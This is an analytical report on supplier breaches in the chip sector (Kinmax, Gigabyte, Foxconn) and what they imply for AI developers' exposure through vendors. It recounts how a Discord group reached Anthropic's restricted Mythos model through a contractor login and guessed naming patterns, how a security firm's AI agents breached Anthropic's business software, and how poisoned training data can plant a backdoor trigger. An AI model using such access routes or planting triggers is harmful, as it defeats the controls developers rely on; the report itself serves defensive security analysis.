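# What chip-sector supplier breaches suggest about AI developers' exposure through vendors

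## Which vendors hold what for chip companies and AI developers

A supplier breach is a security failure at one company that harms a customer. An attacker may copy the customer's files from the supplier's machines, or use the supplier's login to get into the customer's network. The supplier may also deliver an infected machine, or deliver nothing for weeks because its own systems are down. Chip companies have dealt with such failures for a long time. Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay others to make them, TSMC in Taiwan makes chips to other companies' designs, and Intel does both. All of them use outside firms to install networks, supply machinery or build finished hardware around their chips.

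AI developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most advanced AI models, have a comparable range of vendors. (A vendor, or supplier, is an outside company or contractor that provides goods, software, data or services.) Outside workers write and grade training examples, online software stores customer records, and rented data centres run many of the models. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are easier for a thief to use than a chip design, because the model can run on suitable rented hardware, while making anything from the design takes a chip factory.

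### How an extortion attack works

Most of the attackers want money. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports a financial motive for 87% of breaches in manufacturing and espionage for 15%, with some overlap. It summarizes a yearly study that the US telecoms company compiles from almost a hundred contributors.

Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws) in 31% of the breaches in the 2026 data, and by phishing, which tricks people with fake messages, in 16%. In 13%, they used stolen credentials, meaning passwords, access keys, login tokens and anything else that proves identity to a computer. Once inside, an attacker typically looks for more credentials, moves from machine to machine and copies sensitive files. Often the attacker then uses ransomware, which encrypts the originals so that nobody can read them without a key.

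The victim now has reason to pay both to get the key and to keep the copies private, and good backups remove only the first reason. Recorded Future's *Semiconductor Companies Targeted by Ransomware* (2022) describes how the gangs behind this double extortion supply ready-made toolkits to affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a percentage of each ransom. The toolkits let affiliates attack without much technical skill. If the victim doesn't pay, the gang names it on a leak site, a web page for publishing stolen files.

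Some groups steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting the victim's systems. In February 2022 the Lapsus$ group threatened to publish what it said was a terabyte of Nvidia's data. Nvidia refused to negotiate, and the group began leaking the files. They included two certificates that Nvidia's developers used to sign software, and security researchers soon found malware signed with them. In March the group leaked Samsung files that it said included confidential data from Qualcomm, another chip company. If so, the attack on Samsung also exposed Qualcomm's data. Recorded Future counted eight chip companies that ransomware or extortion groups had attacked in 2022 by late September.

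In Verizon's 2026 data, 69% of victims now refuse to pay a ransom. That is probably good for the world, but when a vendor refuses, its customers' files can end up on a leak site too, and the customers may have no say in the decision.

### Why attackers go for the vendor

Some vendors are easier to break into than others. A small firm that installs servers cannot spend as much on security as TSMC or Intel. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found ransomware in 88% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, against 39% at larger organisations. This is consistent with smaller firms being easier to break into but doesn't prove it, because the figures measure how many of each group's breaches involve ransomware, not how often each group is breached.

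The state of vendors' cloud accounts is better evidence. In the 2026 data, only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. Vendors took almost eight months to fix half of their problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions. These are ordinary weaknesses that could let attackers in, though the vendors' customers may be no better at fixing them.

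Other vendors are very large, such as Foxconn, which builds hardware to other companies' designs, and the big cloud providers. They attract attackers because one successful attack can yield several customers' files or connections into several customers' networks. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attackers who break into makers of online business software, steal keys and tokens, and use them to enter customers' systems. On a customer's systems, this activity can look like the vendor's normal work.

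TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers traced many third-party incidents to missing multifactor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more rights than they needed, even though such incidents can look unpreventable to the victim. A customer can often control these things itself, at least for accounts on its own systems.

### Four kinds of harm

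A vendor's failure can reach the customer in four ways, and they call for different defences.

Disclosure of the customer's data means that an outsider obtains information about the customer, or belonging to it, from the vendor. The customer's own systems may be untouched. Even information that doesn't look secret can help an attacker, such as configuration data, which describes how a system is set up and includes settings, addresses, names and default passwords. The breach at Kinmax, a Taiwanese firm that set up systems for TSMC, exposed this kind of data.

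An attacker can use a vendor's access to the customer's systems, such as a login, a key or a network connection, to break into them. The standard example is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, which began at a heating and air-conditioning contractor.

Corruption of what the customer receives means that the goods arrive altered. A factory machine may carry a virus, or a software update may contain an attacker's code. AI adds a variant with no close parallel in the chip sector. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain how an attacker can slip doctored examples into training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. In one demonstration, a model that recognised stop signs mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. Most organisations rely on public or commercial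 datasets because good data is expensive to collect and label, and Smith and Ingram regard that reliance as an opening for supply-chain attacks.

Loss of supply means that the vendor stops delivering, which can do harm even if no files leak. A chip factory can stop production because it lacks a part, and an AI service can go offline when its data centre does.

Disclosure, corruption and loss of supply correspond to the three properties that security specialists traditionally try to protect: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Access can lead to any of these harms, because an intruder inside the customer's network can read, alter or switch off whatever is within reach. One harm can also make another easier, as when leaked configuration data helps an attacker plan a break-in.

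### The vendors on each side

The table lists the main types of vendor, what each usually holds or can access, and the most worrying harm its failure could cause. For AI developers' vendors, the last column gives the closest equivalent among chip companies' vendors. Contracts vary, so a vendor may hold more or less than its row shows.

| Customer | Vendor type | What it holds or can reach | Main harms | Closest chip-side vendor |
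|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company | System integrator, which installs and configures servers, networks and storage | Configuration data, administrators' logins, sometimes a remote connection | Disclosure, access | – |
| Chip company | Equipment maker, which supplies factory machines and their software | Machines inside the factory network, maintenance connections, process settings | Corruption, loss of supply | – |
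| Chip company | Board partner, such as Gigabyte or MSI, which builds motherboards or graphics cards around the chips | Confidential specifications, plans for unreleased products, the low-level software on each board | Disclosure, corruption | – |
| Chip company | Contract manufacturer, such as Foxconn, which builds hardware to the customer's design | Design files, drawings, test results, production capacity | Disclosure, loss of supply | – |
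| AI developer | Contractor working on the developer's systems | Logins to internal tools, and the code or records that the job requires | Access, disclosure | System integrator |
| AI developer | Data vendor, such as Mercor, which hires people to write, grade or label data | Training and test data, instructions and grading rules, workers' personal details | Disclosure, corruption | Board partner |
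| AI developer | Business-software maker | Customer contacts, usage records, support messages, tokens that open connected services | Disclosure, access | System integrator |
| AI developer | Outside tester, which probes models for dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Early access to unreleased models, test methods, unpublished findings | Disclosure, access | Board partner |
| AI developer | Inference or cloud provider, which runs models or rents out the machines for them | Model weights, users' questions and the answers, computing capacity | Disclosure, loss of supply | Contract manufacturer, loosely |
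| AI developer | Server builder | Server designs, data-centre drawings, low-level software, delivery slots | Disclosure, corruption, loss of supply | Contract manufacturer |

The vendors of chip companies and AI developers are most alike among server builders, because some of these builders supply both sectors. Foxconn makes electronics for chip companies and servers for AI data centres, so the 2026 attack on it hit a supplier to both.

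Data vendors resemble board partners in that both may work for several rivals at once. Gigabyte builds products around chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, so it has to know something about each company's plans. A data vendor that serves several AI developers is in a similar position, which is why the breach at Mercor worried more than one of them. But a graphics card goes on to a shop, whereas training data goes into the AI developer's own product, and in that respect a data vendor is more like a maker of factory equipment.

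Of AI developers' vendors, cloud providers are the least like a chip company's suppliers. A contract manufacturer holds the chip design and ships the finished goods, but it does not operate them afterwards. A cloud provider may both hold the model's weights and run the model continuously for users, so a single failure there could expose the developer's most valuable file or take its service offline. Exposure also varies between developers. Google, which owns a large cloud business and designs its own AI chips, depends on outside clouds much less than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

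### How many breaches involve a third party

The most quoted figure for the share of breaches involving a third party comes from Verizon, whose *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* introduced the current measure. By that measure, the share was 9% a year earlier, and it has risen steeply since.

| Edition | Period covered | Confirmed breaches | Share involving a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
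| 2024 | November 2022 to October 2023 | 10,626 | 15% |
| 2025 | November 2023 to October 2024 | 12,195 | 30% |
| 2026 | November 2024 to October 2025 | More than 22,000 | 48% |

The figure of nearly half of all breaches depends on Verizon's definition, which it deliberately made as broad as it could. A breach counts if the attacker came in through a business partner, if the data was held by a company that stored or processed it for the victim, or if the attacker hijacked a software update. It also counts if the attacker exploited a vulnerability in a software maker's product, a criterion Verizon itself called controversial. Verizon reasoned that customers choose their software makers and suffer when those makers' quality control fails. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, defended the 2025 figure on the same grounds in Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The 2026 edition, as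 TechTarget describes it, still includes flaws in vendors' products.

This choice greatly affects the total. In the 2026 data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, so these could account for more than half of the 48%. The total counts both a company that was slow to patch its firewall and a company whose payroll firm lost its files, but most people picture only the second when they hear of a third-party breach.

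Counts that cover only how attackers first got in are much lower. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that 17% of the cloud-related intrusions it investigated in 2025 began with a third-party compromise, SecurityWeek reported. Voice phishing was the most common starting point, at 23%. In India, supply-chain compromise accounted for 15% of initial entries, according to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026). Both samples are narrow, but they suggest that roughly one breach in six starts through a vendor. The upward trend is less in doubt, since IBM has also reported that major supply-chain and third-party breaches quadrupled over five years.

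Changes in the sample also make Verizon's trend harder to interpret. Verizon acknowledges that its contributors come and go, and the number of breaches in the study nearly doubled between the last two editions. So many cases come from extortionists' own announcements that the researchers used only a sample of their ransomware data for the 2025 edition, to keep it from outweighing everything else. Part of the jump from 30% to 48% may reflect whose breaches Verizon learned about. The figure describes the make-up of known breaches, not the chance that a given vendor will fail or that a given customer will be harmed as a result.

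In another way, the figure is too low, because Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures of data as breaches. The figure leaves out vendor failures that only stop a production line or take a cloud service offline, even though loss of supply is one of the harms chip companies know best.

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the nearest category for chip companies is manufacturing, where the third-party share of breaches was 61%. The report has no separate category for AI developers. Its data ends on 31 October 2025, too early to include the attack on Foxconn.

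## Configuration details and contractor logins as a way in

Vendors collect configuration data during ordinary work. A system integrator keeps setup files so that it can prepare a customer's next batch of machines in the same way. These files typically list addresses, default passwords, the software on each machine, and administrator account names. Contractors who test an AI developer's models learn other details, such as how the developer names its models and where on its network it puts them.

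Most configuration details don't give an outsider access by themselves. To use somebody else's computer, an outsider has to know that it exists and where it is, and needs a network route to it and a working login with enough rights for the job. Configuration data mostly gives the location, though a default password can also supply the login if the customer never changed it. A naming convention contains no password, but unlike a setup file, it can help an outsider guess the names of systems that haven't been built yet, if the company keeps to the same pattern.

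Security engineers normally assume that attackers will learn how a system is configured. The idea goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If every company met that standard, a leak of configuration data would only be embarrassing. Verizon's findings on weak passwords and over-privileged accounts suggest that many don't, and leaked configuration data will help attackers find those weaknesses sooner.

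### The Kinmax breach

On 29 June 2023 LockBit, then the most prolific ransomware group, listed TSMC on its leak site and demanded $70 million to keep the company's data private. A researcher at the data-centre company Equinix ranked this as the joint fourth-largest ransom demand to date, according to CRN's *TSMC Blames Data Breach On Attack Against System Integrator*. The demand was about three-quarters of what US agencies said LockBit had taken from all its American victims since January 2020, which was $91 million or more, according to The Record's *Semiconductor giant says IT supplier was attacked; LockBit makes related claims*. SecurityWeek's *TSMC Says Supplier Hacked After Ransomware Group Claims Attack on Chip Giant* reports that LockBit first gave TSMC seven days to pay, then moved the deadline to 6 August.

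*TSMC partner breached by LockBit ransomware gang* (Culafi, 2023) reports that LockBit threatened to publish points of entry into TSMC's network, along with passwords and logins. If the group had those, it had the means to get into the company that makes most of the world's contract-manufactured chips.

TSMC's account was much less alarming. The company said the attackers had hit one of its hardware suppliers, the Hsinchu system integrator Kinmax Technology, and that the leaked information concerned "server initial setup and configuration". Kinmax said it had discovered the attack on its "internal specific testing environment" that same Thursday morning. It said most of the leaked material was installation material that it gave to customers as default configurations. The files also contained customers' names, and Kinmax apologised to those customers.

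TSMC said its review found that the breach had not affected its operations or compromised its customers' information. It stopped exchanging data with Kinmax immediately, and a law enforcement agency took part in the investigation.

LockBit's description and Kinmax's could both refer to the same files. LockBit could have counted default passwords as passwords, and a gang that wants $70 million might call a list of server addresses "points of entry". In the coverage of the case, nobody demonstrated a login that worked on TSMC's systems. The Record describes pictures of some of the stolen data, including a screen from VMware ESXi, a program that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. A picture like that shows that the attackers saw the controls of some system, which could easily have been Kinmax's own test system.

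The attackers' behaviour also suggests that they had no working login. LockBit made its money by encrypting victims' machines, and researchers at the cybercrime-tracking site vx-underground said that one of its sub-groups, the National Hazard Agency, carried out this attack. If the group had been able to get into TSMC's systems, it would have had a strong reason to do so before announcing anything, because stopping chip production would have given it far more leverage than a set of installation files. This is only an inference, but it fits TSMC's account better than LockBit's.

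TSMC said the leak did no harm because every hardware component goes through checks and adjustments, "including security configurations", before it becomes part of TSMC's system. If so, the files at Kinmax described the servers as they arrived, and the default passwords would not have worked on a running machine. The explanation is plausible and the practice is good, but TSMC was vouching for itself only about a day after Kinmax discovered the attack. An intruder can keep an address list for months before using it. TSMC has reported no later intrusion that used the leaked settings, which is stronger evidence than its early statement.

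The case also shows that attackers can use a breach at a small supplier to extort its larger customer. The attack hit Kinmax, but LockBit named TSMC, which has annual revenue above $57 billion. Kinmax, a local integrator, could hardly have raised the $70 million demanded. Other customers may have been in the same position with less publicity. A Kinmax executive declined to tell TechCrunch how many the breach affected. Kinmax's website listed Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco and other large companies as partners, but those are mostly firms whose products it installs, so the list doesn't mean that their data leaked.

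### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to about 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

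The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. The longest public extract of the Bloomberg story, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, describes how they worked. They ran bots that searched unsecured websites, including the code-sharing site GitHub, for details that Anthropic and other developers had left there. They also guessed where Mythos was from the format Anthropic had used for the locations of its other models, which they knew partly from the recent breach at the data vendor Mercor.

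The group also needed a login to use a correct guess, and one member had one that the system accepted. This person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, which Bloomberg did not name, and that work gave them permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software.

Retellings have tended to emphasise one half of the story or the other. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) focuses on the guess and says the contractor helped "at least in part". Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* treats the access as the last in a chain of breaches, with Mercor's breach leading to Anthropic's. That seems too strong, because the group was already collecting details from other places and Anthropic had itself leaked some. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s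 AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recalls that Fortune had learned of the model's existence before the launch from a database that anyone could open. The group might have found the model just as fast without the Mercor files, or might have needed longer, but on Bloomberg's account it could not have got in without the contractor's permission.

Nobody has explained publicly why the permission worked on Mythos. Perhaps the contractor's account had rights to every model in the vendor's environment, including ones that the job didn't require. Perhaps the system checked that the user was a legitimate evaluator and never checked whether this evaluator was allowed this model. Either way, a stricter permission would have turned a correct guess into a refusal. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE, for *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted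 Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), that the breach had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". (A URL is a web address.)

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not mention the Mercor details, the guess or how long the access lasted. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

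Almost everything else comes from one unnamed person. Bloomberg also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but much weaker evidence of how the group got in or what it had done since. Judging by the wording of the extract, the source seems to be the contractor whose access the group used. Such a person would know exactly what happened but would also have a strong reason to make it sound harmless.

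That matters most for the more reassuring parts of the story. According to the source, the members wanted to play with new models and had no wish to cause damage. They asked Mythos to build simple websites and gave it no cybersecurity tasks. The stated reason was to avoid detection by Anthropic, which offers little reassurance because someone with worse intentions could be cautious for the same reason. The source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

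David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people across the approved companies could probably reach the model. He also said that China must already have got into it, but the only evidence he gave was that a Discord group had done so. His point about numbers is stronger, because each approved organisation brings its own staff and contractors, and Anthropic can't know most of them.

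### Cathedral's entry through business software

Six months later a different group, the security startup Cathedral, reached Anthropic's internal records with no known help from leaked naming details or an insider. Former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral in 2026. The startup used AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks without supervision) to look for ways into Anthropic under the company's programme for outside security testing. The Washington Post, which had read a draft of Cathedral's report, published the story on 26 October 2026.

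Cathedral says the agents found a way in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administrative work. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral told the software makers about the flaws but has not publicly named the makers, for security reasons.

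Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the fullest account of its reply in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The systems held some business contact details for customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. The researchers did not reach customers' messages to Anthropic's models, the models' answers, the source code or the model weights. Anthropic told federal officials about the incident and disabled the affected software until its makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

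The companies disagree about how the test went and how much it matters. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. It described the result as a wake-up call for every company in the United States in the draft, which Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes.

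Both companies have something to gain from their versions of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with three federal agencies and had already been valued at $1.4 billion. Anthropic relies on a reputation for care to sell its models. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, had less at stake. He reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that connecting outside applications to company systems is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better.

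Anthropic's defence also contains the best evidence of the danger from vendors. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the company's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the outside products only after giving up. Anthropic presumably offered this as proof that its own software withstood the attack, but it also means that the same attackers, with the same tools, got in through a vendor's product. The failed attempt may also explain the 12 hours, if Cathedral counted only the time spent on the successful attack. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had already criticised the company for relying on conventional business software.

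Criminals use such routes too. In April 2026 the cloud development company Vercel disclosed that intruders had reached its internal systems by compromising Context.ai, an outside tool that one of its employees used. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that hackers then offered to sell what they said were Vercel customers' credentials.

### Does a reachable model make configuration data more useful?

TSMC lost configuration data and reported no intrusion as a result. Anthropic's naming conventions leaked, and people who knew them were using a restricted model on its first day. Such details are probably more useful against an AI developer than against a chip factory, though for narrower reasons than these two outcomes suggest.

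The main reason is that a model that partners and contractors use from their own offices has to accept outside connections, so anyone who finds its address can immediately try to log in from anywhere. A factory server normally sits on an internal network, and someone who has its address must still get onto that network, which usually takes a separate break-in.

An intruder also has less to do after getting into an AI developer's systems than into a chipmaker's. Someone who entered TSMC's network with Kinmax's files would still have had to find valuable designs or process settings and copy them out unnoticed. The Discord group had what it wanted as soon as the model answered. It didn't need to copy the weights, because Anthropic's restrictions were meant to limit who could use the model's abilities, and the group could use them through the ordinary connection.

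AI developers also routinely give logins to testers, evaluators and early customers while preparing a release, whereas few outsiders need an account on a chip factory's production servers. If Lindner's figure of thousands is roughly right, anyone who learns a naming pattern has a fair chance of knowing somebody with an account. That is how the details and the login were combined in April, and it took almost no hacking skill.

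The strongest argument against giving the configuration details much weight is that outsiders can often work out where private models are without a breach at a data vendor. Developers publish the names and addresses of the models they sell, because customers need them to connect, and the private models often follow the same pattern. This argument is mostly convincing. As far as anyone can tell, the details in the Mythos case only saved the group some searching, and the contractor's excessive permission mattered more. But a login that reaches unreleased models is of little use to someone who doesn't know where they are, so the details made an existing login more useful. Kinmax's files could have done the same for a dishonest contractor at TSMC.

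A developer that hosts a model on machines it controls can quickly switch off access, including for an intruder who depends on a login. A chip company lacks this defence because it cannot recall a stolen design. Anthropic switched off access in June 2026 for a different reason. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using its newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it complied by disabling both for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

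A developer has to notice misuse before it can respond by switching off the model. Anthropic's monitoring picked up some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, but the Discord group apparently went on for two weeks, until a journalist asked. If Bloomberg's source is right about the dates, only the group and its friends knew during that time, so the power to switch off the model did nothing to limit its use. One likely explanation for the difference is that agents probing for flaws look like an attack, while a contractor's account asking for a simple website looks like ordinary work. The group chose its tasks to avoid notice.

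Leaked details are more useful when people outside can reach the system, whether it belongs to a chip company or an AI developer. AI developers, like chip companies, take delivery of servers with default settings, and Kinmax is an exact precedent for those machines. Chip companies also use online software for sales and personnel much as Anthropic does, so Cathedral's agents might have done as well against one of them. But AI developers happen to have put their most valuable product on a system that outsiders can reach.

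If, as Cathedral's result suggests, AI agents can find an unknown route into a well-defended company in half a day, attackers may soon have less need for leaked configuration details, because they can find a way in without them. But agents could also make leaks more useful, since they could test a leaked list of addresses much faster than a person could. It isn't clear which effect will be larger, but neither makes it any safer to rely on attackers not knowing where systems are.

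AI developers can apply TSMC's precaution to their hardware, because if a customer changes every delivered setting, the supplier's files no longer match the machines in use. The precaution has no direct equivalent for a hosted model. A developer could give each new model a random name to stop outsiders from guessing it, but every authorised tester would have to know the name and could pass it on. A better safeguard is to list the models each outside account may use and refuse access to any other, even if the user knows exactly where to find it.

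## Designs and data-centre drawings held by hardware makers

Kinmax's files described the settings of servers at delivery. The companies that build the servers hold much more. A board partner such as Gigabyte has to fit another company's processor onto a circuit board, supply it with power, connect it to memory and adapt the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine and controls its parts. To do this, it needs the chip company's electrical specifications, list of known faults and debugging instructions well before the chip goes on sale, so that boards are ready at launch.

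A contract manufacturer such as Foxconn receives its customer's circuit diagrams, board layouts, metalwork drawings, assembly instructions and procedures for the tests that a finished unit must pass before it ships. If it delivers whole racks of servers, already cabled and tested, it may also need diagrams of how the machines connect to one another and to the customer's network.

Copies of a drawing accumulate through ordinary work at a hardware maker. Design engineers, purchasing staff, testers and repair staff all want the same drawing, and each group may keep its own version. Parts makers get extracts, and people email attachments to colleagues at other plants. The manufacturer has little reason to delete the documents for old servers while the customer might still send one back for repair. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) obliges the manufacturer, but not a thief, to keep all this confidential.

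### The Gigabyte attack of 2021

TechPowerUp reported that the ransomware group RansomEXX attacked Gigabyte in the week of 2 August 2021 and that the company shut down systems at its Taiwan headquarters. PC Gamer's *Hackers threaten to leak 112GB of Gigabyte's confidential docs* reported that on 6 August Gigabyte confirmed an attack on a small number of its servers.

The Record's *Motherboard vendor Gigabyte hit by RansomExx ransomware gang* (2021) reproduces the extortion message, in which the group claimed to have downloaded 112 GB of files, many of them "under NDA (Intel, AMD, American Megatrends)". American Megatrends (AMI) writes firmware that many manufacturers put on their boards. The message also listed the files' sources, which BleepingComputer's *Computer hardware giant GIGABYTE hit by RansomEXX ransomware* identified as Gigabyte's internal network and an AMI code repository. As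 proof, the group showed pictures of four confidential documents: an AMI debugging document, an Intel paper on "Potential Issues", a schedule for Intel's Ice Lake D processors, and an AMD revision guide, which lists a processor's known faults.

Gigabyte apparently didn't reach an agreement with the group, which soon published an initial 7 GB of data that included confidential AMD documents, according to TechPowerUp's *GIGABYTE, AMD & Intel Confidential Documents Published Online*. Laptop Mag's *AMD and Intel suffer from data leak in active Gigabyte ransomware attack* (2021) reported that the leak also contained source code for Intel Manageability Commander, a tool for administering computers remotely.

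In July 2023 the security company Eclypsium disclosed two serious flaws in AMI's firmware for management controllers, the small computers inside servers that let administrators control the servers remotely. Its researchers had found the flaws by studying AMI source code from the Gigabyte leak. Together, the flaws let anyone who could reach a controller over the network take it over without a password. AMI issued fixes, but criminals had already had nearly two years to read the leaked code.

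This leak harmed AMI, which supplied firmware to Gigabyte, as well as the chip companies. It also endangered people who had never bought anything from Gigabyte, because other server brands used AMI's firmware.

### The stoppage at Mount Pleasant

Foxconn's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, makes servers, including some for AI. According to TMJ4 News' *Network outage halts production, impacting workers at Foxconn’s Mount Pleasant campus* (2026), the outage began at about 3:30 a.m. on Friday 1 May 2026, when the night shift stopped work and went home. The morning shift clocked in and waited. At about 1 p.m., Foxconn emailed staff that production would stay shut down through Saturday.

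One worker gave the news site DysruptionHub more detail for *Foxconn confirms cyberattack after Wisconsin production outage* (2026). There was no Wi-Fi at 7 a.m. The timecard terminals were down, so people filled in paper timesheets, and managers told them not to log in to any computer. A security guard also told them to disconnect their phones from the Wi-Fi. Employees soon suspected a hack.

The restart was repeatedly delayed. On Monday 4 May, workers who drove in for their shift had to turn back in the car park, and the first shift did not run on Tuesday either. An assembly operator told TMJ4 that the shutdown covered every building and all production. Office staff at their desks tried to get online through their own phones.

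On 7 May Foxconn acknowledged a "technical issue" at its Wisconsin sites and described plant operations as stable. Four days later an extortion group called Nitrogen listed Foxconn on its leak site, and on 12 May the company confirmed a cyberattack. In its brief stock-exchange notice, *Cyberattack on Certain North American Operations* (2026), Hon Hai (Foxconn's formal name) wrote under possible losses only that the affected factories were returning to normal production. That same day, a worker at Mount Pleasant disagreed, telling TMJ4 News in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack as workers report slow recovery* that some internal systems had only just come back and most people were standing around.

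Foxconn did not name a factory in its public statement. Some outlets have written that it confirmed the attack on Mount Pleasant, but this is a safe inference from the two statements rather than an explicit confirmation. Production seems to have stopped completely for most of a week and then run slowly for at least several more days.

No customer has publicly reported a late delivery because of the attack. A delay of a week or two is small compared with the time it takes to build a data centre, and Foxconn has more than 230 factories, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyber Attack by Nitrogen Ransomware Hits Foxconn, Disrupting North American Operations*. But few factories anywhere can assemble and test liquid-cooled AI servers, and a worse attack could stop one for much longer. In 2020 another group encrypted more than 1,200 servers at a Foxconn plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and destroyed about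 30 terabytes of backups. According to Ticong (2026), in *Hackers Claim 11M Files Stolen From Foxconn, Supplier to Apple and Nvidia*, researchers at the incident-response company Coveware found that Nitrogen's program for attacking VMware servers can corrupt files so badly that even the attackers can't restore them. A manufacturer without good backups could therefore pay the ransom and still be unable to recover its files.

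### What the Foxconn files contain

Nitrogen claimed to have 8 terabytes of data in more than 11 million files. It described them as "confidential instructions, projects and drawings" from Intel, Apple, Google, Dell, Nvidia and others. CyberScoop's *Major tech manufacturer Foxconn confirms cyberattack hit North American factories* quotes Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, who said that Nitrogen's recent claims came without a working list of files and with mostly older pictures, so the group may be exaggerating its thefts to get bigger ransoms.

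Reporters could check only the samples. In the first batch, AppleInsider (2026), a news site that covers Apple, found board layouts, documents on temperature sensors and financial papers from Foxconn's operations in Houston, Texas. Most of it seemed to come from an electrical engineering team, and none of it was recognisably Apple's. A later article from AppleInsider (2026) describes a second batch, which included more than 30 confidential Apple documents, all apparently genuine. They include drawings of server parts from late 2025 and March 2026, specifications for server racks from 2020 to 2023, and an overview of a server project called Matterhorn.

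The second batch also held files from other companies:

- Nvidia files on several of its eight-GPU boards for AI servers, and on the computing trays of its GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, which put 72 GPUs in one rack
- AMD's specification for the board that carries its MI300X AI chips, and a guide to designing motherboards for its server processors
- Intel instructions for debugging server boards, with details of their security layers
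- a test document for a piece of Google server hardware
- board designs for a Hewlett-Packard server

About 30 companies are named, including the makers of connectors, capacitors and other small parts. The Apple rack specifications were three to six years old, which is consistent with a manufacturer that seldom discards drawings.

AppleInsider judged the Apple papers by their format, the design software used to make them and the Apple managers named as authors. Apple has not confirmed that they are genuine, but drawings from March 2026 are hard to explain unless Nitrogen got into Foxconn's files that spring. Nitrogen therefore probably stole real, recent documents, though a few dozen of them can't show that it has 8 terabytes.

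*Nitrogen Ransomware Claims 8TB Theft from Foxconn's Wisconsin Plant*, a post on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, lists "network topology diagrams for Google and Intel data centers" among the samples. It quotes an analyst, Mark Henderson, who said the diagrams, if authentic, were maps of live infrastructure that could help someone find weaknesses in data centres around the world. The post does not name Henderson's employer.

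Reports of data-centre network maps may come from a misreading of circuit drawings. AppleInsider's first article also mentions network topology, for AMD, Intel and Google projects, but describes the files as relating to processors, sockets and other components. CPO Magazine lists "I3C/I2C topologies". I2C and I3C are standards for short links between chips, so a drawing of an I2C topology shows which chips on a board share a set of wires and reveals nothing about a building. Someone who saw "topology" and "Google" on one page could easily have confused the two. Nitrogen may have real network maps among the files it hasn't shown, but the public evidence for them is weak.

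Greig reports in *Foxconn confirms cyberattack impacting North American factories* that Foxconn would not say how many factories were affected. The company did not tell CyberScoop when the attack happened or which systems and data were involved, and it declined to confirm to reporters whether the attackers had taken customers' information. It has not publicly confirmed any encryption or ransom demand. Apple and the other companies on Nitrogen's list did not answer CyberScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether Foxconn told those companies more in private.

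### Other attacks on hardware makers in 2026

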